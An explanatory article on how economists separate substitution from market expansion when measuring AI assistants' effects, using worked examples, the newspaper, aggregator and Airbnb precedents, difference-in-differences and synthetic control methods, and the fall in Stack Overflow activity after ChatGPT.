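# Telling substitution from market expansion in the measured effects of AI assistants

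## What substitution, complementarity and market expansion mean

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. People may use one in place of a website, a worker or a service, and they may also use it for things that would otherwise not have been done. Economists distinguished between these two uses for many earlier products. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they have tried to do the same for AI, using data on question-and-answer sites, web search, freelance work and jobs.

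Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, cite an estimate by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that questions on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Programmers probably didn't suddenly have less to ask. They may well have asked more questions than ever, but somewhere that forum counts do not cover.

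### Four quantities

Consider an invented forum that gets 100 questions a week. An assistant arrives and nothing else changes. Soon the forum gets 70 questions a week and the assistant gets 430. Of those 430, 30 are questions that people would otherwise have posted on the forum. Nobody would have asked the other 400 anywhere. The forum is the incumbent here, meaning the website, worker or service that people used before the assistant was available. Four numbers describe what happened:

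- Diversion is use that moves from the incumbent to the assistant: 30 questions.
- New use is use of the assistant that would not otherwise have happened: 400 questions.
- The incumbent's net change is the difference between its use with and without the assistant: a fall of 30.
- The change in the whole market counts the forum and the assistant together: from 100 questions to 500, a rise of 400.

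Growth in that last total is market expansion, provided that it would not have happened without the AI.

The 30 diverted questions are 30% of the forum's former traffic but only 7% of the assistant's use (30 out of 430). The other 93% of use took nothing from the forum. The forum's owner can therefore describe the diversion as large and the assistant's maker can describe it as small, and both are accurate.

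Someone with only the forum's records sees the fall from 100 to 70 and nothing else. Very different events would leave the same records:

| Situation | Forum | Assistant | Diverted | New use of assistant | Extra questions on forum because of assistant | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 430 | 30 | 400 | 0 | 500 |
| No new use | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Traffic in both directions | 70 | 430 | 50 | 380 | 20 | 500 |

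In the last row, 20 people a week ask the forum about code from the assistant that does not run, so the forum's net loss understates the diversion. A researcher could use the assistant's logs to identify the "no new use" case, where total use is much lower, but not to distinguish the other two, because the forum's traffic is the same in both and so is the assistant's. That would require knowing what people would have done without the assistant. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, and the net loss of 30 depends on it too. If the forum would have received only 85 questions without the assistant, the assistant accounts for a loss of only 15.

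A raw count of prompts also tends to exaggerate how much the market has grown, because a person may type five prompts to settle what one forum thread would have settled. If so, the 30 diverted problems generate 150 of the assistant's 430 prompts, and the diverted share of its use is 35% instead of 7%.

### Using two services together

Economists call two goods substitutes if making one cheaper or easier to get lowers demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. An assistant and the forum are therefore substitutes if better access to the assistant lowers demand for the forum, and complements if it raises it. In the invented example they are substitutes, even though total use grew fivefold. A finding of market expansion therefore does not rule out substitution, or vice versa.

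Heavy use of both assistants and forums by the same people can be seriously misleading as evidence that the two are complements. *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (Gentzkow, 2007) showed this problem in a study of the print Washington Post, its free website and a rival print paper, the Washington Times. The study used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003. Readers of the Post's website were more likely than other people to read its print edition. Controlling for age, education, income and similar traits removed about two thirds of this correlation, but what remained was still clearly positive.

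Two explanations fit that pattern. Reading one edition may make the other more worthwhile, which is true complementarity. Or some people simply like news, and so read a lot of it in every form. The working-paper version, Gentzkow (2006), *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, expresses the first possibility as an interaction term:

Γ = (value of both − value of online only) − (value of print only − value of neither)

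Γ is how much reading the online edition changes the added value of reading the print edition. In a model with two goods, the goods are complements if Γ is positive, substitutes if it is negative, and independent if it is zero. Many people may read both editions because Γ is high or because their tastes for the two are correlated. Data on who reads what at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations, and the same data would fit near-perfect substitutes or near-perfect complements.

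Gentzkow also used the fact that some people had internet access at work or a fast connection at home, which made the website easier to read but should not have changed the appeal of a printed paper. If the editions were complements, those people should have read more print. The survey also asked about reading over the last day and over the last five weekdays. A news enthusiast who treats two papers as alternatives will read both often, but tend to read them on different days. Someone who finds that each paper adds to the other will tend to read both on some days and neither on others.

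A version of the model that ignored differences between readers implied that the website had added about $11 million a year to the print edition's profits. The full version, which allowed for some readers having a stronger taste for both editions, implied that the website had reduced print profits by about $5.5 million a year and print readership by 27,000 a day, or 1.5%. The site had some 406,000 local readers a day, so this is one lost print reader for every 15 online.

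The model also splits the website's audience much as in the forum example. Of those who read only the website on a given day, 27% would have read the print Post if the site had not existed, and almost 70% would have read none of the three papers. That last group includes people who would have watched television news or read another paper, so how much of its reading counts as market expansion depends on how the researcher defines the market.

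The reversal rests on the assumption that internet access at work is unrelated to a hidden taste for news. This is debatable, since office workers may differ from others in that taste, but it is reassuring that adding detailed controls for occupation and industry made a simpler estimate slightly more negative. The exact magnitudes are less certain because prices barely varied in the data, which made the estimates depend more on the model's functional form. Gentzkow concluded that online papers did not appear to threaten the survival of print. That forecast now looks too optimistic, though newspapers had other problems besides their own websites. The estimates also date from the early 2000s. An estimate of substitution applies to the products available at the time, and AI products change faster than newspapers did.

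A later paper, *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway* (Pires et al., 2025), also lets each pair of newspapers be substitutes or complements, but it captures differences in taste only through observed traits. In the Washington data, relying on observed traits alone still gave the wrong sign.

### News aggregators

News aggregators are the closest precedent for AI search. Google News shows headlines and short excerpts from many publishers, with links to the full articles. Readers may scan the page and stop there, or they may discover articles they would never have found otherwise. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) calls the first the substitution effect and the second the market expansion effect. Publishers feared substitution, and in Spain they obtained a law requiring aggregators to pay for excerpts. Google responded by closing its Spanish news service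 on 16 December 2014.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the closure to measure both effects. From the browsing records of Spanish users of Microsoft products, they matched 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not but who read news in the same way *after* the closure, when neither group had the service. Any difference in reading between the two groups before the closure measures the effect of Google News. The method assumes that using the service left no lasting habits. Consistent with that, the two groups' reading did not diverge after the closure.

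When Google News was available, its users viewed about 20% more news pages in total, including the aggregator's own pages, and about 10% more pages on publishers' sites. The 10% is a net figure, because users opened 29% more articles but 8.5% fewer of the publishers' front pages. For the 20 largest publishers, these two effects cancelled out, leaving no detectable change in total page views, while smaller publishers gained 26%. A publisher with unchanged traffic could still have lost money, because front pages earn a large share of advertising revenue.

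Calzada and Gil compared Spanish outlets with foreign ones over time, a method known as difference-in-differences, and found that the closure cut daily visits by between 8% and 14%. Athey and colleagues also found a fall in visits, but their results differ on direct visits to publishers' sites. In their 2016 draft, Calzada and Gil reported that direct visits fell after the closure and found no evidence of substitution. In Athey and colleagues' matched browsing records, Google News users visited publishers directly less often while the service existed. The browsing records seem the better guide here because they follow the same people before and after the closure, although they cover only desktop users of one company's software.

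An earlier dispute supports the same conclusion. For about seven weeks from late December 2009, Google News carried no articles from the Associated Press, a large American news agency, while Yahoo! News still did. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, found that 28% fewer Google News users went on to visit news sites, relative to users of Yahoo! News. Traffic to Google News held steady, which they interpret as a sign that people were not using it merely to scan headlines. The steady traffic is weaker evidence, since readers may not notice within a few weeks that one agency's stories are missing.

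Together, the aggregator studies are fairly strong evidence that a service can display publishers' material and still send them more readers than it takes. They are a poor basis for predicting the effect of AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, point out that an aggregator mainly routes readers to linked pages, whereas an AI summary can answer the query itself. Zhang and colleagues expect whether a summary takes or sends more readers to depend on the content, because a summary can replace a page of facts but may lead people to a discussion whose value lies in reading it in full.

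### Airbnb and hotels

Airbnb entered a market where the incumbents, hotels, could run out of rooms. Farronato and Fradkin (2022), in *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry*, modelled demand in ten large American cities to estimate what Airbnb's guests would have done in 2014 without it. Assuming hotels had unlimited rooms at unchanged prices, only 29% to 33% of Airbnb bookings were new, meaning that the guest would not have taken a hotel room instead. When the model limited hotels to their actual number of rooms and let them raise prices, the new share rose to 62% overall, and to 87% on nights when hotels were nearly full.

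The guests and their tastes are the same in both calculations, but the alternatives open to them differ. Diversion therefore depends partly on the incumbent, because a guest is not diverted from a hotel that had no room for them. Likewise, an assistant that answers a legal question does not divert the user from a lawyer if the user could not have found or afforded an appointment.

The lower range is close to an input of the model, so it warrants some caution. Airbnb had surveyed guests in four cities about what they would have done without it. The share who ruled out a hotel ranged from 19% to 42% by city, and Farronato and Fradkin fitted their demand model to the average of 32%. In a Morgan Stanley survey that covered more kinds of destination, the share was 58%. Hypothetical questions like these are easy to ask about AI assistants too, but the answers will depend just as much on who is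 asked.

Without Airbnb, hotels' revenue would have been 1.6% higher, partly because the average room would have cost about $1 more per night. Competition lowered the price for guests who never considered staying in a private home. An incumbent can therefore lose income from customers it keeps, and a count of guests would not show that loss.

### From products to human work

AI also affects demand for workers through price. Displacement is a fall in demand for human work because AI does tasks that people used to do. If AI lets a translator finish each document in fewer hours, translation may become cheaper, and customers may then order more documents. Total human hours fall only if the reduction in hours per document outweighs the increase in orders.

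A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose that AI removes a share s of the human hours needed per unit of output, that labour is the only cost, that hourly pay stays the same, and that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. Hours per unit and price then both change by the factor (1 − s). Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity, the quantity sold changes by the factor (1 − s)^(−e). Multiplying hours per unit by quantity gives the change in total human hours:

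(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

When AI removes 40% of the hours per unit, so that s = 0.4, the results are as follows, with the starting level set to 1:

| Elasticity e | Price | Quantity sold | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 1.29 |

Output grows in every row, but human hours grow only when the elasticity e is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 29% more but human hours fall by 23%, so displacement can occur even in an expanding market.

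The simple formula overstates human hours if labour is only part of the cost or if sellers keep part of the saving. Suppose that labour is half of the cost, or that it is the whole cost but sellers keep half of the saving. The price then falls by 20% instead of 40%. With e = 1.5, human hours fall to 0.84 of their former level, whereas the simple formula gave a rise to 1.29. Demand would need an elasticity of about 2.3 to keep hours constant. Fees for the AI also lower human hours because they limit the price cut.

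A different failure occurs if AI can produce extra units with no human help, because more orders then need not mean more human work, however elastic demand is. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point through the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The paradox can carry over to labour if demand responds strongly to price and if human skills remain a necessary complement to the tasks that AI takes over. The formula does not show when this second condition fails. As s approaches 1 with e above 1, it absurdly predicts that demand for human hours grows without limit.

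The elasticity of demand can also change over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries. Jobs in these industries grew with productivity for a century or more, because demand was highly elastic while the goods were expensive. Once demand was satiated, further productivity gains reduced employment. An occupation could therefore gain work from early AI tools and lose it to later ones, even if people used the tools in the same way.

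### Automation and augmentation

Analysts who sort records of conversations with assistants often label a chat as automation when the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation when the user works through it with the assistant. These labels describe only how one user and one program divided a piece of work, so they do not by themselves show whether the effect on workers is good or bad. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who has argued that the distribution of AI's gains depends on whether it mainly augments labour or replaces it. His claim is about the economy, not individual chats.

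When a shopkeeper has an assistant write an entire complaint to a supplier, the use is labelled automation, but no worker has lost anything if the shopkeeper would never have paid someone to write it. When a designer works closely with an assistant and finishes each job in 40% less time, the use is labelled augmentation. But if clients respond weakly to the lower price, with an elasticity of 0.5, the hours of design work fall by 23%, as in the table.

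The person who loses work may not appear in the conversation. When an assistant guides someone through a tax return, it augments that user but displaces any accountant the user would have hired. To tell whether demand for accountants fell or rose, a researcher would need to know how many such users would otherwise have hired one, and how many new clients came to accountants because of what an assistant told them.

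## How difference-in-differences and synthetic controls build a counterfactual

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts in the month before an AI assistant launches and 700 in a later month. The assistant may have caused some of the drop, but forums lose posts for many reasons. Old threads already answer the common questions, moderators tighten the rules, or companies hire fewer programmers. A before-and-after comparison counts all of these as effects of AI, because it uses 1,000 as the counterfactual, the number of posts the forum would have received without the assistant.

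Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate how much the outcome would have changed without the assistant. Suppose a second site covers topics the assistant handles badly, and its posts fell from 500 to 450 over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed site | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Comparison site | 500 | 450 | −50 |

Effect = (700 − 1,000) − (450 − 500) = −250

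The counterfactual is now 950 posts, the exposed site's old level minus the 50 posts the comparison site lost. The result estimates the incumbent's net change, not diversion or new use.

With more sites and more months, researchers usually run a regression:

posts(i,t) = α(i) + φ(t) + β × D(i,t) + error

Here D equals 1 for an exposed site after the launch and 0 otherwise. The site fixed effect α(i) absorbs whatever is permanently different about site i, such as its size. The time fixed effect φ(t) absorbs whatever moves all sites equally in month t. The remaining change, β, is the effect of the AI. With the four numbers above, the regression gives site effects of 1,000 and 500, a time effect of −50 and a β of −250, the same estimate as the subtraction. The regression is more useful with more data, because it averages many such comparisons and supplies a standard error. Researchers normally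 cluster that standard error by site, because one month's posts resemble the next month's, and treating them as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, ran a regression of this kind on Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities. Their exposed group included 26 communities that give practical advice, and their comparison group was 90 hobby communities. They compared the six months before the launch with the same months a year later so that seasonal swings would cancel out.

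Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the assumptions behind the method:

- Parallel trends: without the AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. The groups may differ in size, but not in how they would have moved.
- No anticipation: nobody changed their behaviour before the launch because they expected it. This is easy to accept for ChatGPT, which few people outside OpenAI were waiting for, and harder for a product announced months ahead.
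- No spillovers: the AI did not affect the comparison group. If the assistant also took some of the comparison site's 50 lost posts, the exposed site really lost more than 250.

### Posts or percentages

The comparison site lost 50 posts, which is also 10% of its posts. If the exposed site would have lost 10% too, its counterfactual is 900 and not 950:

Effect = (700 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (450 ÷ 500) − 1 = 0.778 − 1 = −22%

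On this reading, the AI reduced the site's posts by 200. The calculation in levels gave a reduction of 250 posts, or 26% of the counterfactual in that calculation. Both methods use the same four numbers and differ only in their assumptions about what would have happened at the exposed site without the AI. They would have agreed if both sites had started with 1,000 posts and the comparison site had fallen to 900, so the choice of method matters most when the groups differ in size.

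Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) stress in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that parallel trends in logs, which means equal percentage changes, generally rule out parallel trends in levels. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* when a researcher can ignore the choice between the two. Essentially, part of the population must be as good as randomly assigned to the two groups, and the outcomes of everyone else must have a distribution that would have stayed stable over time. Neither condition is likely to hold for websites, because the forums ChatGPT could imitate were not chosen at random and web traffic is rarely stable. A study of platforms therefore has to defend the scale it uses.

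For posts and visits, percentage changes are usually better than absolute changes, because a public holiday removes a share of a site's traffic rather than a fixed number of visits. Absolute changes can also produce a negative counterfactual. If a forum starts with 40 posts and its comparison site loses 50, the forum's counterfactual is −10 posts.

Taking logs of the counts gives percentage effects but fails for small forums, because some months have no posts and zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add 1 to every count before taking logs, but this distorts the result when counts are small. A rise from 1 post to 2 is an increase of 100%, but after adding 1 it becomes a rise from 2 to 3, or 50%. Ibrahim and Zaki used this fix, but they kept only communities with a median of at least 100 posts a month, where the extra 1 hardly matters.

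A Poisson regression avoids the problem by modelling the expected count directly:

expected posts(i,t) = exp(α(i) + φ(t) + β × D(i,t))

The percentage effect is exp(β) − 1, which in the example is again −22%. Poisson regression can handle zeros, and the counts need not follow a Poisson distribution as long as the effects multiply in this way. Researchers tend to prefer it when counts are low or often zero and a proportional effect is plausible. It also gives large sites more weight than a regression on logs does. If large forums lost 30% and small ones lost nothing, the Poisson estimate would be closer to the change in total posts, while the log estimate would be closer to the change at a typical forum.

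### Event studies and trends before the launch

A single β does not show how an effect changes over time. An event study instead estimates a separate coefficient for each period before and after the launch, relative to a reference period, usually the last one before the launch. When researchers plot the coefficients in order, those after the launch show whether the effect grows or fades. Those before it should be close to zero, since the AI could not yet have had any effect. If they slope up or down instead, the groups were already diverging before the launch.

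A flat line before the launch supports the parallel trends assumption but does not prove it, because the assumption concerns what would have happened afterwards without the launch. Roth and colleagues repeat an example by Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. Boys and girls grow at about the same rate until around age 13, when their heights diverge. Boys have bar mitzvahs at 13, but the bar mitzvahs do not cause the divergence. Similarly, a downturn in hiring that began just after November 2022 would leave the earlier lines flat and still bias a comparison between programming forums and other sites.

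The line may also look flat only because the data are noisy. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, studied this using simulations modeled on 12 published economics papers. With one period before the event and one after, equally noisy, a steady drift between the groups is as hard to detect before the event as after it. If there is no true effect and the usual test misses the drift half the time, the study will therefore report a false effect half the time, ten times the nominal 5%. In the worst of the 12 cases, a drift that the test would miss half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. The bias can be even larger in samples that pass the test, because when chance hides the drift before the event, it often exaggerates the drift afterwards. Roth found this extra bias in most of the papers.

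Abadie and colleagues still recommend the test. They simulated studies based on American divorce laws, half of them with diverging trends, and found that the studies that passed the test were less biased on average than the full set. This is compatible with Roth's result, which concerns the bias of studies that pass despite diverging trends. Abadie and colleagues' average also includes sound studies, which make up a larger share once the test has removed some of the bad ones. The test is therefore useful for rejecting designs, but a study that passes still needs another argument for parallel trends.

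Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a more informative use of the earlier periods, which Roth and colleagues describe. Instead of asking whether the trends were exactly parallel, the researcher assumes that any departure after the launch was at most M̄ times the largest departure seen before it. Suppose that, before the launch, the gap between the two forums never changed by more than 40 posts from one month to the next. Ignoring sampling error, the estimate of −250 for the first month after the launch then becomes a range:

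| M̄ | Largest possible bias | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly parallel) | 0 | −250 |
| 1 | 40 | −290 to −210 |
| 2 | 80 | −330 to −170 |
| 6.25 | 250 | −500 to 0 |

To believe that the AI had no effect, a reader would have to accept a departure more than six times as large as any seen before. That would be strong evidence of an effect. But drift can accumulate, and a departure of 40 posts a month could add up to 240 by six months after the launch. An estimate of −250 would then barely exclude zero, even with M̄ at 1. Estimates of long-run effects are therefore much more fragile than estimates for the first weeks.

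### When access arrives at different times

Some AI products reach countries or users in stages, and people start using them on different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. The ordinary regression with unit and time fixed effects can then give badly wrong estimates, even if trends are parallel. In a small example from Abadie and colleagues, recast here with two countries, the outcome would be zero throughout without the AI. The AI raises it by 1 in the first period of access and by 4 in the next.

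| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (access from period 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B (access from period 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every true effect is positive, but the regression estimate is −0.5, the average of two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, A gains access and B does not, which gives a sensible estimate of (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. Between periods 2 and 3, B gains access and A's status does not change, so the regression uses A as the control. But A's outcome is still rising because of the AI, so the comparison subtracts part of the AI's effect and gives (1 − 0) − (4 − 1) = −2. This error is a real risk in studies of AI assistants, because people need time to learn what the assistants are good for and the products keep improving.

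Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's estimator avoids the problem by never using a unit as a control once it has access. For each group g that gains access at the same time, and each later period t, it computes:

Effect(g,t) = average change in group g since the period before it gained access − average change over the same time in units still without access at t

The researcher then averages these effects using explicit weights, such as the size of each group. In the example, the estimator gives 1 for country A in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because every country has access by then, so it misses the effect of 4. A missing estimate is still better than a negative one. Another solution, by Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess, fits the fixed effects only to observations without access, then uses them to predict the outcomes the other observations would have had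 without it.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 staggered specifications from 116 economics papers. Switching to the newer estimators reversed the sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, but much of this was noise, and the two estimates also differed significantly in only 2.8% to 3.9%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise for business journals, which publish many studies of online platforms. Signs reversed in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons, and in 7.2% to 10.2% the estimates also differed significantly. Proserpio's figures come from fewer than 30 papers, so a single paper can shift them. Even so, they suggest that a staggered study of a platform should report one of the newer estimators, especially if every unit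 eventually gains access, because the lack of never-treated units was the clearest predictor of reversals for one of the two estimators Proserpio tested.

### Synthetic control

Often no single site resembles the exposed one. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed synthetic control, which builds a comparison unit out of several imperfect ones, known as donors. It chooses a weight w(j) for each donor j to minimise the squared gap before the launch:

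sum over periods before the launch of [exposed(t) − Σ w(j) × donor j(t)]²

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In this invented example, neither donor moves in parallel with the exposed site, but an equal mix of the two matches it exactly:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed site | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Donor A | 900 | 900 | 900 | 880 |
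| Donor B | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Half A, half B | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 940 |

The estimated effect is 700 − 940 = −240. A match over three months could easily be luck, particularly with many donors to choose from, but a match that lasts for years is much less likely to be. The limits on the weights keep the mix within the range of its donors, so no mix of smaller forums can match the level of the largest one.

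With only one exposed unit, ordinary standard errors make little sense, so researchers run placebo tests, treating each donor in turn as if it were the exposed unit. They compute the ratio of each unit's typical prediction error after the launch to its typical error before the launch, then see where the exposed unit's ratio ranks.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) applies the synthetic control method to mathematics papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, with other subject areas as donors. From January to August 2026, researchers posted 47,127 mathematics entries, compared with 42,113 for synthetic mathematics, a gap of 11.9%. Mathematics ranked first of 15 subject areas, which gives a placebo probability of 1/15, or 0.067. This is the lowest probability possible with 15 areas, so missing the conventional 0.05 threshold is little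 evidence against an effect. Repeating the comparison for the same months of earlier years is a more useful check. Mathematics came out 6.6% below its synthetic version in 2025, but above it by 1.9% the year before and by 1.1% in 2023. These differences are all smaller than the 2026 gap, but the method can evidently be off by more than half the 2026 gap in an ordinary year. Researchers in the donor subjects use AI too, so at best the gap measures how much more AI raised output in mathematics than in those subjects.

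Synthetic difference-in-differences, by Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues, combines the two methods. It weights the donors so that their average outcome moves in parallel with the exposed unit's before exposure, though the two may differ by a constant amount. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the donors' later outcomes. A penalty spreads the donor weights across many donors.

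Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, applied all three methods to the same data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT with 27 where it did not. The estimates are per 100,000 people:

| Outcome | Average level | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
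|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 | +595 (not significant) | +646 |
| Code repositories | 1,098 | +1,657 | +465 (not significant) | +205 (not significant) |
| Developers | 527 | +579 | +14 (not significant) | +52 (not significant) |

The plain difference-in-differences estimates are not credible, because they imply that ChatGPT roughly doubled the number of developers within about four months. They are probably too large because the outcomes are measured in levels. If the countries with ChatGPT already had far more developers per head, the same percentage growth everywhere would have given them much larger absolute gains. The weighted methods remove most of this distortion for developers and repositories. But even the estimate of 646 extra uploads is hard to believe, since it is 87% of the average. The study also counts the whole last quarter of 2022 as exposed, although ChatGPT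 launched on 30 November. The table is therefore more useful for showing the problems with these methods than as evidence on productivity.

### Few clean donors for a worldwide launch

Synthetic control works best when one place changes and many similar places do not. ChatGPT became available to most of the world's internet users on the same day, which left few unaffected places to use as comparisons.

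In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) used a version of synthetic control to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's launch on visits to Stack Overflow. Their donors were the 1,000 most popular websites, with daily traffic estimates from September 2022 to March 2023. They chose the weights by LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and, unlike the original method, allows negative ones. The synthetic site tracked Stack Overflow closely until the launch. Afterwards, Stack Overflow had about 1 million fewer visitors a day than the synthetic site, a gap equal to about 12% of its traffic just before the launch.

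The main weakness of this estimate is its donors. The most popular websites include search engines and reference sites, whose traffic ChatGPT could also have raised or lowered. With some 1,000 candidate donors and only about 90 days of data before the launch, a close fit is also easier to get than it looks. Much of the daily movement in Stack Overflow's traffic is the difference between working days and weekends, which many sites share, so a close match shows little about how the sites would have moved over several months. Three months of autumn data also cannot show which donors behave like a programming site over Christmas and the New Year. The fall is probably real, since question counts fell too, but the 12% estimate should have wide error bars.

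A researcher can instead choose donors for a specific reason, even if far fewer qualify. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms that ChatGPT should not have affected. These included a mathematics forum, as well as Russian- and Chinese-language programming forums whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT.

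Restricting an assistant does not guarantee that people won't use it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports that researchers used ChatGPT more for science in countries where it was prohibited. If people in the donor countries use the assistant despite restrictions, the comparison will tend to understate its effect.

Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in spring 2023, which allowed a design closer to the ideal because access changed in one country but not in its neighbours. Donors can have access to AI in this design, as long as that access stays the same. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found a sizable but short-lived drop in the output of Italian programmers. They also used a generalised form of synthetic control to study Italian use of Tor, a network that helps people get around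 such blocks, and concluded that output recovered because programmers had found ways to reach ChatGPT. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available throughout, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes. Researchers can therefore use the ban to estimate the effect on programmers of losing one assistant for a few days, but not the effect of having no AI.

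Most studies compare topics or occupations that AI can handle well with those it handles badly. Both groups contain AI users, so the estimate measures only the effect of being more exposed to AI.

### Launch dates and actual use

A study that compares behaviour before and after a launch averages over people who use the assistant and people who do not. If non-users' behaviour does not change, and users and non-users were equally active before:

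average effect after launch = share of people who use the AI × average effect per user

A 10% fall in a forum's posts could mean that 20% of its members halved their posting, or that half of its members cut theirs by a fifth. If the fall later reaches 20%, the assistant may have improved, or more people may have started to use it.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, measure effects from the time each person began using a chatbot. Using desktop browsing records for 2022 and 2023, they counted people as adopters if they visited a chatbot at least once a week for three consecutive weeks. Only 2,041 of 74,940 regularly active people (2.7%) qualified. If everyone had visited some website equally often and the adopters had then halved their visits, total visits would have fallen by just 1.4%. A study of the same panel that measured effects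 from a chatbot's launch date could easily miss that drop. The true share of users was higher, because the definition is strict and the data leave out phones.

Another difficulty is that people choose when to adopt. Someone may start using a chatbot in the week a university course begins, when their searches and website visits would have risen anyway. Padilla and colleagues compare earlier adopters with later ones. This avoids comparing users with people who never adopt, but it does not make the timing random. Because everyone in the sample eventually adopts and the measured effects built up slowly, the ordinary regression would give misleading estimates here.

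Comparing earlier with later adopters also misses effects on everyone else. If a forum's best contributors leave for a chatbot, people who have never used one will find fewer answers there and may leave too. Both groups of adopters are exposed to this loss, so the comparison subtracts it, and multiplying the effect per adopter by the number of adopters can understate what the forum lost. Comparing the forum with an unaffected site before and after the chatbot's launch would include the loss.

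## The fall in Stack Overflow activity after ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four other question-and-answer sites. Two are programming forums whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. The other two are for mathematics, Mathematics Stack Exchange at university level and MathOverflow at research level. ChatGPT was a poor substitute for the mathematics sites at the time, since its free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

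The data are weekly counts of posts (questions and answers) from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, covering 48 weeks before ChatGPT's launch and 25 after it. A regression on the log of posts, with fixed effects for site and week, estimates Stack Overflow's average loss over the 25 weeks at 15%. The decline built up slowly, became steady about two months after the launch, and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

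The same researchers' preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), gave the loss as 16% in its summary, while the published paper's summary gave 25%. The summaries quote different measures of the same decline, since both versions report an average loss of 15% or 16% and a loss of about 25% by the end of the study period. The preprint used data back to 2019 and let each site follow its own straight-line trend, so the agreement between the two averages is a useful check. Zhang and colleagues cite the 25% as a fall in questions, but it covers answers too. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, and that estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

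These figures are less certain than they look. The standard error on the 15% implies a 95% range of roughly 5% to 24%. That error accounts for shocks that hit every site in the same month, but not for lasting problems at a single site. A placebo ranking would not help much, because with five sites even the largest fall has a placebo probability of 1/5. The speed of the fall is more persuasive. Stack Overflow's weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, then fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months.

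### When 25% is a lower bound

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites as well. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If ChatGPT reduced posts on the comparison sites by 5%, Stack Overflow's true loss was 1 − 0.75 × 0.95, or about 29%. AI-written posts on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the loss.

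This reasoning covers only errors that make the estimate too small. If Stack Overflow would have fallen 5% further than the other sites even without ChatGPT, the true effect is 1 − 0.75 ÷ 0.95 = 21%, rather than 25%. The 25% figure is therefore a lower bound only if the sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. The five sites did move in similar ways during 2022, apart from local events such as the Chinese New Year and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the result holds when the Russian and Chinese sites are excluded.

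The researchers did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023. Capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what activity looks like without AI. This design therefore cannot measure AI's effect on the much larger falls that came later.

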